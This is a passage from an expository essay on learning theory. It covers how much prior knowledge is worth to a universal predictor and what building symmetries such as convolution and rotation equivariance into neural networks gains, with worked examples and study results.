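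The same difference appears when a task comes in episodes. A designer could restart the predictor for each episode and put all earlier episodes in the store. The limit on regret then applies to each episode separately, so the total can grow with the number of episodes. If the limit is 50 bits and there are 100 episodes, total regret may reach 5,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore recommend a single continuous history if the aim is a low total loss. Restarting makes more sense if an episode may not follow the pattern of earlier ones and the aim is to do well in that episode.

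### How much a better-informed rival can gain

If knowledge belongs in the starting point, a designer would like to know how much a predictor loses by lacking some of it. The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues answers this. Let p be the code of a rival predictor. The information that p holds about the data x beyond q is the number of bits by which adding p to the store would reduce the loss:

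I_q(p : x) = (loss of M^q on x) − (loss on x with both p and q in the store)

The theorem is that, for every rival and every sequence x,

(loss of M^q on x) − (loss of p on x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + O(1)

The constant depends only on the reference machine. With an empty store, this is the earlier result about M. A rival chess program with a large opening book may be far ahead of M, but if the designer puts the same book in the store, the book no longer gives the rival a lead.

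The proof is short. A predictor with p in its store can run p, so it does about as well as p. So p's lead over M^q is at most about the loss with q in the store minus the loss with p in the store. Adding q to a store that already holds p raises the loss by at most a constant, so the lead is at most the benefit of adding p to a store that holds q, up to a constant.

Suppose the loss on x is 10,000 bits with q in the store, 9,500 with p and 9,300 with both. Then p holds 700 bits of information about x beyond q, and the theorem limits the rival's lead to 700 bits. The actual limit is 500 bits, because q also holds 200 bits that p lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also give this sharper form.

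A rival could still be a problem if it held a lot of new information, and their second theorem limits how much a procedure can be expected to put there. Let r be a program that reads q, uses as many random bits as it likes, and writes a predictor p. On average, the information that p holds about x beyond q is at most the length of r plus a constant, and also at most the information that r already held plus a constant. A 300-bit program can therefore add at most about 300 bits on average, and its chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits is around one in a million.

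Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to designers too. If all physical processes are computable, an engineer who writes a predictor is a computable process working from existing information. The engineer can copy everything they know into the store but can't create more information about the unseen data by thinking hard about the design.

This suggests a test for what a learner is missing. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an image classifier that tells water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake with the classifier's training data in its store, a better general-purpose algorithm won't help. People avoid the mistake because they know something that isn't in the training data, and someone has to identify that knowledge and supply it. If M^q would not make the mistake, the data were sufficient and the algorithm is at fault.

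The theorem doesn't account for how hard the knowledge is to use, because M^q has unlimited time to search its store. It also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the predictor must instead name the next bit and is scored by its number of mistakes, then for every strategy there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. One of the two trivial rivals, "always 0" and "always 1", is right at least half the time on that sequence, even though neither holds any information about it.

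### Records and rules

In simple statistical models, a prior and a record of observations can be exactly interchangeable. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and all values of θ are equally plausible at first. This uniform prior is the Beta(1,1) distribution. Under Bayes' rule, each head adds one to the first number and each tail adds one to the second, so seven heads and three tails give Beta(8,4), whose density is proportional to θ^7 (1 − θ)^3.

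A designer who believes that the coin probably favours heads can therefore start with a Beta(8,4) prior, or start with a uniform prior and report ten tosses, seven of them heads. Either way, the probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, and it drops to 8/14 if the next two tosses are tails. Both methods give the same predictions after any further tosses, so later data can't distinguish them.

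The ten tosses can be invented only because the coin model ignores everything except the total numbers of heads and tails. A universal predictor also uses the order. If the invented record were seven heads in a row followed by three tails, the predictor might learn that pattern instead of the frequency. An invented record therefore has to be realistic in every respect the predictor could detect, including those the designer knows nothing about.

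Some knowledge doesn't correspond to any record, even in the coin model. Hutter discusses the claim that all ravens are black, which in this model means that θ is exactly 1. Under the uniform prior, this claim has probability zero and stays there after any number of black ravens. After ten black ravens, the model gives a probability of only about 1 percent that the next thousand will all be black. If the prior instead puts half its probability on θ = 1 and spreads the rest uniformly, the same ten ravens raise the claim's probability to 11/12, and the probability for the next thousand becomes about 92 percent. No finite number of observed ravens would turn the uniform prior into this mixed prior.

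Rathmanner and Hutter compare priors to the axioms that mathematicians add to logic for a particular subject. "All ravens are black" is knowledge of this kind, since it is a general rule rather than a record of observations, such as ten black ravens. The universal prior avoids the problem of zero weight because it gives every computable rule some weight from the start, though a rule may start with much less weight than its competitors.

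Suppose the true hypothesis starts 90 bits behind a rival, meaning its weight is 2^90 times smaller, and each observation favours it by 0.01 bits on average. That is about as much evidence as one toss gives about whether a coin lands heads 56 percent of the time or half the time. The two hypotheses then draw level after 90/0.01 = 9,000 observations. If the designer knows the true hypothesis and raises its weight by 90 bits, they start level.

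| Observations | Odds for the true hypothesis, original prior | Odds for the true hypothesis, changed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^90 | even |
| 1,000 | 1 to 2^80 | 2^10 to 1 |
| 9,000 | even | 2^90 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 2^10 to 1 | 2^100 to 1 |

A designer who has 9,000 real observations can get the same benefit by using them as a prefix, but having only the rule is not enough.

During this delay, the predictor favours the wrong hypothesis, but its log loss is only about 0.01 bits per observation, so the total is about 90 bits, as the general bound requires. The delay is more serious for an agent. If the best action differs between the two hypotheses, the agent may choose the wrong action for thousands of cycles, and the harm depends on the stakes in each cycle, not on how similar the predictions are.

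The conditional weight 2^(-K(ν|y)) lets programs copy from y but does not assume that y is true. If y contains the rule, hypotheses that use the rule become shorter, and the 90-bit deficit disappears if it was due to the length of the rule. But a file that states the rule and calls it false would shorten the same hypotheses by nearly the same amount. Hypotheses that contradict the rule also keep their weight, apart from a constant factor. Conditioning on y can therefore bring a rule level with its rivals, but it can't put the rule ahead of a rival that was equally simple without y. To assert that the rule is true, the designer has to set the weights by hand or choose a machine that favours the rule, and either choice gives up the protection of Hutter's argument.

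### Telling the agent a rule in words

A designer could instead write the rule as a sentence and show it to the agent. Like the encyclopedia, the sentence helps only after the agent has learned to read and has learned how often such sentences agree with its other observations.

Such an agent can learn a rule from one sentence. Suppose the source is right 99 times in 100, and the rule starts 90 bits behind its rival. If the rival is true, the source could have written the sentence only by mistake. With about 2^90 equally likely mistakes, the chance of this one is 0.01 × 2^(-90). The sentence therefore cancels the 90-bit deficit and makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of the rule, which is more evidence than 9,000 observations provide.

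The result depends on how the source makes mistakes. If this rule is a popular error that accounts for half of all the source's mistakes, the sentence shifts the odds by a factor of only 0.99/0.005, or 198. That is less than 8 bits, which leaves the rule more than 82 bits behind. Repeating the sentence won't help much, since the agent should expect the same source to repeat the same mistake.

The prefix route can therefore supply rules as text, but only if it also supplies a large record that connects sentences with the things they describe. Such a record may be well worth including for a general agent, which will read many rules, but it would make little sense for a controller that needs to know only one rule.

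A sensor's known error rate is an example of such a rule. Suppose the designer knows from the manufacturer's data sheet that a smoke detector gives the wrong reading 1 percent of the time. A designer who works with the prior can describe every environment as a process that determines whether there is smoke, followed by a step that flips the reading 1 percent of the time. The agent then accounts for the error rate from the first reading.

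To supply this knowledge as a record, the designer needs pairs that each show the reading and whether there was smoke. The uncertainty in an estimated error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 pairs.

Readings without the true values may never be enough to show whether a detector is faulty. A faulty detector in a building without fires and a perfect detector in a building with many tiny, brief fires could produce exactly the same readings, in which case the ratio between the weights of these two hypotheses never changes. This doesn't affect prediction, since both hypotheses predict the same readings, but an agent has to decide whether to call the fire brigade. One line of the data sheet is enough to tell the hypotheses apart, provided that the designer can put that line into the prior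 or the agent can read it. Engineers do something similar when they build a known symmetry into a neural network instead of collecting examples of it.

### If the machine is a free choice

Letting the designer choose the machine revives an old objection to the whole theory, that its predictions depend on this choice. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, because the second needs a counter. But a "gruesome" universal machine can have primitive operations that make the second program shorter, and a predictor based on that machine expects a one next.

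The name refers to Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. An object is "grue" if it has been observed and is green, or if it has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, and a language in which "grue" is the basic word makes "all emeralds are grue" the simpler theory. Neth argues that Solomonoff's theory can't justify predicting that the next emerald will be green unless there is a reason to prefer the natural machine. If any machine is allowed, the preference for simplicity seems to mean nothing.

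Defenders of the theory usually reply that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate, because the predictions of any two machines almost surely converge. Neth accepts this theorem for the sake of argument but notes that it doesn't help with the finite number of emeralds we can observe.

Sterkenburg adds that the agreement between machines is weaker than it sounds. The average loss per symbol becomes the same for any two fixed machines as the data grow, but if the machines are chosen after the data, the ratio between the probabilities they give to those data can be anything. On some sequences, two such predictors never come to agree.

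Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. M is guaranteed to predict well eventually because its mixture gives every hypothesis in its class some weight. The same predictors can also arise from random program bits that are not fair coin flips, and the link between short programs and high probability then disappears. On this view, preferring short programs is one of many ways to write down a set of assumptions.

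This criticism weakens the claim that the universal prior is objective. It matters much less to a designer who wants to put knowledge into the prior and so never wanted a neutral starting point. But it does mean that the theory offers no independent check on the designer's assumptions. A designer can build false assumptions into a machine as easily as true ones, and the hypotheses that follow from them will look just as simple.

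Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, given a suitable code. They replace simplicity with accessibility, an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. On their view, a predictor is accessible if someone with the information in q could reach it, and the accessible predictors are the short programs that can read q.

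Their example is again the functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where the natural guess is that every number maps to itself. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the three examples (4, 8 and 11) equally well but maps 0 to 9. Anyone can write a predictor that settles on the first function after seeing one example. A predictor that settles on the second before seeing all three would need something equivalent to the examples in its code. The second function is therefore inaccessible at that stage, and losing to a predictor that somehow used it would be no cause for regret.

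The choice of machine also becomes less important. If the designer has access to a better machine, its interpreter can go into the store, and a program then needs only the interpreter's address to use that machine. Programs that use a strange machine nobody has any reason to build would still be long, because they would have to include its whole interpreter.

This is a good answer for a designer choosing a machine. The designer includes all the information available and is guaranteed that no other predictor within reach will do much better. It doesn't answer Goodman, because someone whose store was full of programs about grue would get the same guarantee for the opposite prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their guarantee concerns the alternatives open to the predictor and doesn't assume that the world is simple.

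The guarantee is also for M^q, which no computer can run, and Neth's main argument is about the programs that would have to approximate it. Every computable predictor gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and the excluded sequences vary between predictors. For example, a predictor that treats each bit as a fair coin flip gives an endless run of zeros a probability of zero, while another computable predictor may be certain of it. After a million zeros, the first still gives a probability of one half to the next bit being a one. The convergence theorem requires two predictors to give zero probability to the same events, so it doesn't apply to this pair, and the same evidence can even drive two computable predictors further apart. A designer could require all approximations to exclude the same sequences, but this would itself be a substantial assumption about the world. The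 starting point may therefore keep affecting any system that a computer can run, however much data the system receives.

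## Building structure into practical models

When the ideal learner isn't given a rule, it loses at most the number of bits needed to state that rule, but only because it weighs every program from the start. A model trained on a real computer adjusts the numbers in a single formula until it fits the examples. Such a model may need thousands of examples to learn a rule that takes 50 bits to state, and it may never learn it.

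A model with a known rule built in needs less data, because it doesn't have to learn the rule, and less computation, because training never considers functions that break it. Most of the evidence for this comes from neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. The designer's assumptions determine which weights exist and which must be equal.

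### How a convolution works

Convolution is the best-known assumption of this kind. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 can be applied to a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, dark on the left and bright on the right. At each position, the filter covers three adjacent pixels, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the products. Over the first three pixels, this gives 0. One pixel to the right, over 0, 0, 9, it gives 9. The next two positions give 9 and 0, so the output is 0, 9, 9, 0, which is nonzero only where the brightness changes.

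If the bright part starts one pixel further right, the row is 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9 and the output is 0, 0, 9, 9. The output has moved by one pixel too. A function f is equivariant under a set of transformations if transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output:

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the set

Here the transformations are shifts. A function is invariant if transforming its input doesn't change its output, so that f(g·x) = f(x). The sum of the filter's outputs is 18 for both rows, so the sum is invariant as long as the edge stays well inside the picture.

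A colour image works the same way in two dimensions. Suppose the image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the layer should produce 64 numbers at every pixel. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels and all three colours has 27 weights. It slides over the image, which has a border of zeros added so that the output is also 32 by 32. The layer has 64 such filters, so it has 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights.

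A fully connected layer makes no assumption about the image. Each of its 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 outputs has a separate weight for each of the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, for a total of about 201 million weights. The counts in the table exclude the constants that layers usually add to their sums. The middle row is for a layer that computes each output from a 3 by 3 window but uses different weights at every position.

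| Layer | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 201,326,592 | 201,326,592 |
| 3×3 windows, separate weights at each position | 1,769,472 | 1,769,472 |
| 3×3 convolution | 1,728 | 1,769,472 |

The convolution encodes two assumptions about images. The first is that only the pixels next to a point matter for describing it, which cuts both the weights and the multiplications by a factor of about 114. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, which cuts the weights by another factor of 1,024 but leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. The second assumption also reduces the data needed, because each filter can learn from 1,024 places in every image.

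Both beliefs can be wrong. On a scanned form, the same digits may be a date in one box and a price in another, but a convolutional layer has to process them the same way. Stacking layers makes the belief about neighbours less restrictive, because two 3 by 3 layers together cover a 5 by 5 window and further layers widen it.

### How many examples a symmetry saves

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that having fewer weights can't fully explain why convolutional networks need fewer training examples. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one if some of its weights are zero and others are equal to each other, so the difference must lie in which weights training finds.

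Their argument starts from a symmetry of the training method. Suppose someone applies the same rotation of the input space to all training and test images, so that each new input is a blend of all the old pixels. A fully connected network that starts from Gaussian random weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent will do exactly as well as before. It therefore does not favor functions of individual pixels over functions of blended ones, and it can learn a task only if it could learn every rotated version equally well.

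A simple task shows how much extra data this can require. Each input has d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. A model with one weight shared by all d positions needs only one example. A learner with the rotation symmetry can only use the overlap between a new input and the inputs it has seen. With fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of all new inputs have no overlap with any of them, and on those the learner can only guess, so it will be wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

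The main theorem proves a wider gap. Each input consists of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. To get below a fixed error rate, any learner with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

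The proof counts the rotated versions of the task that differ from one another on at least a fraction ε of inputs. There are at least (C/ε)^(d(d−1)/2) of them, for some constant C. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the number of labels needed to pick out the right version is at least the base-2 logarithm of that count, which grows as d². For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, 2d is 3,072, so d(d−1)/2 is about 1.2 million.

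The theorem has narrow assumptions. Li and colleagues constructed the task, and the convolutional network that solves it pools its outputs over blocks of inputs, which suits a comparison of two halves. The lower bound also doesn't cover Adam, a popular training method, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. This breaks the rotation symmetry and keeps only the symmetry under reordering the pixels. For such methods, Li and colleagues prove a weaker gap on another task, telling whether two white pixels in a row of d are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. With 12 examples, the convolutional network that best fits the data is perfect with probability 99.9 percent, however long the row is.

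Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate the saving for symmetries in general. Kernel regression predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, and for this method it follows from how the error shrinks with the number of examples n:

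error ∝ (σ² · V / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and s measures the target function's smoothness by the number of derivatives it has. V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging all inputs that the symmetry treats as the same.

If the symmetry consists of a finite number of transformations, |G|, merging divides V by |G| and leaves d unchanged, so each example is as useful as |G| examples would be without merging. For the four quarter-turns of a square image, 1,000 examples are as useful as 4,000. Ten interchangeable objects can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the gain could in principle be a factor of that size.

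Continuous symmetries can also lower d, which makes the error fall faster. Suppose the inputs have six dimensions, s is 6, and rotations in space remove three dimensions. The exponent then rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes 1,000 times as many examples without the symmetry and about 316 times as many with it. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

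These results assume that the target function is smooth and obeys the symmetry exactly, and that the examples are independent draws from an input space of finite size. They also concern kernel regression, which very wide neural networks resemble in some conditions but ordinary ones may not. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) adds that, for functions on a sphere, the gain reaches the full factor |G| only in the limit of many examples. The gain can be much smaller with little data, when a designer would most want the help.

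It is not yet clear from measurements whether neural networks follow the same law. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to recognise a pattern of 1 to 12 petals around a centre, and recorded how many examples each network needed to reach 80 percent accuracy. If the theory carries over, doubling the number of petals should double the advantage of a network with the right rotations built in, which is a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes. Adly found a slope of 1.28, but the more cautious of two uncertainty ranges runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so the advantage could grow as predicted or not at all. A repeat with more finely spaced sample sizes gave a slope of −0.82.

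### Learning forces between atoms

Chemistry is a better test, because the symmetry is exact and each training example requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. A model of atomic forces takes the positions and types of the atoms in a molecule and predicts the molecule's energy and the force on every atom. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network without this rule built in has to learn the same chemistry again for every orientation.

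Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. One had no rotation symmetry built in. EGNN tracks arrows that turn with the molecule, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule turns, and eSEN uses more detailed geometric quantities that turn in more complicated ways. In all four, the error fell as a power of the amount of data or computation, but the exponents differed widely. The table uses these exponents to give the factor by which data or computation must grow to halve the error.

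| Network | Power for data | More data to halve the error | Power for computation | More computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry | 0.31 | 9 times | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 6 times | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.403 | 6 times |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a data-poor setting, with only 1 percent of the molecules (about 340,000) and 100 passes over them. The network without the symmetry began to memorise its examples, and its progress stalled. Training it on randomly rotated copies of the molecules, a form of data augmentation, fixed this and restored the power of about 0.14 it had with the full data. But the eSEN network, which has the symmetry built in, also kept its better power, so its lead still grew with computation.

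The effect is puzzlingly large. Rotations in space have only three dimensions, while a molecule with 30 atoms has 90 coordinates. By the formula for kernel regression, going from 90 dimensions to 87 should barely change the power. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry must do more than reduce the dimension, but they have no theory of what else it does. Other differences between the four networks may explain part of the effect. The best evidence against this is a comparison within eSEN, where using more detailed geometric quantities also improved the power.

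### The complexity of a general predictor

Every built-in assumption makes a model better at some tasks and worse at others. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no single short program can learn everything that is reasonably simple.

The theorem is about computable predictors that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point, however late that point comes. If a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, then

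K(p) ≥ n − c

for a constant c that doesn't depend on p or n. A predictor that covers everything up to a million bits therefore needs about a million bits itself.

For any computable predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence on which p is always wrong by choosing, at each step, the bit that p does not predict. A program for this sequence needs only p and a short instruction to flip its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. Since p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n, so K(p) + c > n. Limiting running time doesn't avoid this result, because the sequence takes hardly longer to produce than p's predictions.

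Legg also shows that about n + 2 log n bits are enough. The predictor stores one number, h, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After k bits of data, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit using one that agrees with the data. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that never stop printing can print that much, and the data eventually rule out all the wrong ones. However, a designer can't use this construction because no general method can compute h.

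The theorem only partly supports the practitioners, because it concerns predictors that learn *all* sequences up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever. The tasks people care about might also be ones that simple predictors can learn despite the tasks' complexity.

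The complexity can also come from training data instead of a designer. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* applies Legg's theorem to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The program that trains a transformer is fairly short, and by the theorem it must fail on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. The trained model that people use is a different predictor, and it is extremely complex, mostly because of the text it was trained on.

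### Hard constraints and soft preferences

The assumptions built into a convolutional layer are hard constraints, since no setting of its weights can express a function that violates them. This is equivalent to giving all such functions a prior probability of zero, so no amount of data can raise their posterior probability above zero.

Building a false assumption into a model can cause errors that more training data won't fix. Suppose the designer of a handwritten digit classifier builds in the rule that turning a digit upside down doesn't change what it is. The rule is harmless for 0 and 8, but it makes the classifier treat 6 and 9 as the same digit. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, the classifier will get at least a tenth of all digits wrong.

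A model with a soft preference for the same rule would recover from the mistake. Suppose the rule starts with a lead of 20 bits over the hypothesis that orientation matters. Each 6 or 9 reduces that lead by one bit, because the rule can give the right answer a probability of only one half. The lead is gone after about twenty of these digits, or about a hundred digits in total. If the rule had been true, the preference would have reduced the data needed by almost as much as the constraint.

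In Adly's experiment, one network averaged its output over the right number of rotations, but used 0.7 times the correct angle. It had the same number of weights and did the same amount of computation as the network with the correct angle. Yet it needed more data than a network with no constraint, and this result, unlike the estimate of the saving, held up under every method of analysis Adly tried. A constraint helps because it is true, and making a model less flexible isn't enough.

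Even a true constraint can do harm. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) lists faster training and smaller data requirements among the advantages of a symmetric network, but also asks whether the smaller set of functions still contains good solutions. For some shallow networks, the set doesn't, because building in the symmetry removes useful functions along with useless ones. Training may also become harder, since the path from random starting weights to a good solution might pass through functions that break the symmetry.

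Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue for flexible models with a soft preference for simplicity. They use a standard bound for a model h that trains on n independent examples. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K(h) is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. A model that compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples will, with 99 percent probability, have an error rate on new data at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. A huge network is safe if training leads it to a solution with a short description.

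Goldblum and colleagues present evidence that training does this. They took tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged each row as if it were a picture, and trained convolutional networks on them. The data have no spatial structure, so the assumptions behind convolution are useless. The networks nevertheless found compressible solutions, and the bound accounted for most of their accuracy. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, even when their weights were random. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks share a general bias toward simplicity that suits many subjects, and that designers need fewer special assumptions than they tend to think.

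Designers can also make specific beliefs soft. In *A standard transformer and attention with linear biases for molecular conformer generation*, Gurev and Rumbell (2025) used a transformer to find the shapes a molecule can take. A transformer computes a score for how much each atom should attend to every other atom. They subtracted a penalty from this score that grows with the number of chemical bonds between the two atoms. Convolution would have excluded distant atoms entirely, but here a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. Their transformer had 25 million weights and did better than the leading model without rotation symmetry, which had 64 million.

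Soft preferences also have a weakness. Ebtekar and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Wilson, describe a dilemma in which a designer can rule out either of two failures in advance, but not both. With a small set of allowed functions, a learner's error on new data will probably be close to its error on the training data, but both may be high if the set contains no good function. With an unlimited set and a soft preference, the learner can always fit the training data, but it may do badly on new data if the preference doesn't suit the problem.

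Augmentation lies between the two approaches, since it encourages a symmetry through the data without enforcing it. It also works for changes that are hard to build into a network, but the model learns the symmetry only approximately. For a simple linear model trained on random rotations, *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) finds that the remaining asymmetry is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rotations, so making it ten times smaller would take about a hundred times as many rotated copies.

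A finite symmetry is easier, because a model can go through all the transformations. Adly trained one network on all the rotated copies and averaged its answers over all rotations at test time. This network exactly matched the one with built-in symmetry at every stage of training. Without the averaging, it never reached the target accuracy. The gap between building in a symmetry and teaching it may therefore depend on how much computation the model does when it answers.

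### Whether the advantage lasts

All these savings matter most when data are scarce. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argued that the benefit of building in "how we think we think" is temporary, and that general methods that use more computation do better in the long run. One of his examples is computer vision, where networks that assumed only convolution and a few invariances greatly outperformed earlier systems with hand-designed image features because they assumed less.

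Ebtekar and colleagues note that convolutional networks have since largely given way to methods with even weaker built-in structure, such as the vision transformer. This network cuts an image into square patches and learns from data how much each patch should draw on every other, near or far. It still applies the same weights to every patch, so it keeps some of the assumption that patterns mean the same everywhere, but it drops the assumption that neighbours matter most.

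*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) had already given evidence that networks could learn such beliefs. It measured how much the outputs of image networks change when the input shifts slightly, and found that model size, the amount of data and the training method could affect this more than the architecture. Convolutional networks were also less symmetric than their design suggests, because their layers create details too fine for the pixel grid, and these change when the image moves.

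If a model's structural assumptions are slightly false, a model with weaker structure should eventually predict better. Suppose a constraint reduces a learner's log loss by a million bits by ruling out functions it would otherwise have to test, but adds 0.01 bits on every example because it isn't quite true. The constraint lowers the learner's total loss until it has seen 100 million examples, and raises it after that. If the constraint is exactly true, it never becomes harmful, but the million bits become a smaller and smaller part of the total.

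Shift symmetry and locality hold only approximately in photographs, but the rotation symmetry of physics is exact, so it is the fairer test of whether true structure stays useful as computation grows. Building in the symmetry might reduce the error by a constant factor, which is equivalent to a fixed multiple of computation. It might instead improve the exponent in the power law by which error falls with computation, in which case the equivalent multiple keeps growing.

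Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide, with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. At every budget, the transformer with built-in symmetry had about half the error of the standard one. By their fitted curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The gap was much wider with few distinct examples, but augmentation removed the extra gap when training repeated the same examples thousands of times.

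The advantage could be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted operations, and two models with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in training time. The symmetric network was harder to run efficiently, so its 13-fold saving in operations might save almost no time on real hardware. The researchers' central estimates also give the standard transformer a slightly better power. If those estimates were exact, the two curves would meet at about 10^27 operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. But the powers are uncertain enough that the curves may never meet.

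The standard transformer also had built-in assumptions. Brehmer and colleagues designed both networks so that the order of the inputs didn't matter and each object could only move as a rigid whole. Early tests showed that enforcing rigidity helped substantially. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding one more assumption to a model that already has several.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's later results on atomic forces suggest that the power changes. The ranking was the same when they measured training time in hours, so slow hardware doesn't explain the result. They also tested a compromise in which a network without built-in symmetry was penalized during training whenever its predictions broke the symmetry. The penalty made each training step take about six times as much computation and left the power for computation unchanged.

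Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same collection of molecules. They gave a standard transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates, with no rotation symmetry and no rule about which atoms interact. After training, the attention between two atoms in its early layers fell off roughly as the inverse square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do. Most of this decline happened within 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of specialised networks usually place a cutoff by hand. In later layers, attention extended further when an atom had few neighbours, whereas a fixed cutoff can't adapt in this way. A version with a billion weights was competitive in accuracy on some measures with eSEN, the best network in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison, for the same training computation.

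The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found transformers unstable in their setting, so they used another type of network for the version without symmetry, and it got worse as they added layers. Its poor power may be due to that design as well as to the missing symmetry. Kreiman and colleagues compared their transformer with eSEN at a single large budget, which shows that a general network can catch up, but not what happens at ten times that budget. Training both networks at several budgets on the same molecules would settle the matter.

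Protein models have a similar history. AlphaFold 3 (2024), which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, has no built-in rotation symmetry and relies on augmentation. According to *Zatom-1* (2026), its success persuaded much of the field that symmetric networks are slower, harder to train and generally worse. The paper introduces a transformer for molecules and materials, and also tests a version with rotation symmetry. On molecules, the symmetric version learned faster and scored higher than the original. Because the two versions are so similar, this comparison isolates the effect of symmetry better than most, although it doesn't cover materials.

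So far, exact symmetries have held up better than beliefs about which parts of the input matter to each other. The transformer that learned its own cutoffs could adapt them to each atom's surroundings, which a fixed cutoff can't do. Building in rotation symmetry, by contrast, improved results in both closely matched comparisons, one by Brehmer and colleagues and the other by the developers of Zatom-1. This is not a general rule, because *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* refers to studies in which enforcing a symmetry hurt performance or made training harder. Another argument against building in rotation symmetry is that the more complicated network needs more resources. There is less dispute about symmetries that are easy to build in. Kreiman and colleagues found that their transformer could learn on its own that the order of the atoms in the list doesn't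 matter, but they still advise building this in because it is easy to do.

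## What encoded data are worth to a learner with limited computation

The transformer that Kreiman and colleagues trained on molecules received each atom's coordinates as plain numbers. If the coordinates had been compressed, it would first have had to learn to decompress them. The ideal learner would lose little from this extra step, at most about as many bits as the decoder contains, or 100,000 bits in the earlier example of a compressed picture. But a real learner has to find the decoder first, and the computation this takes can grow exponentially with the decoder's length.

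### How long a blind search takes

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes, and the logarithm has base 2, so doubling the running time adds one bit to the score. A program of 1,000 bits that runs for a billion steps has a score of about 1,030.

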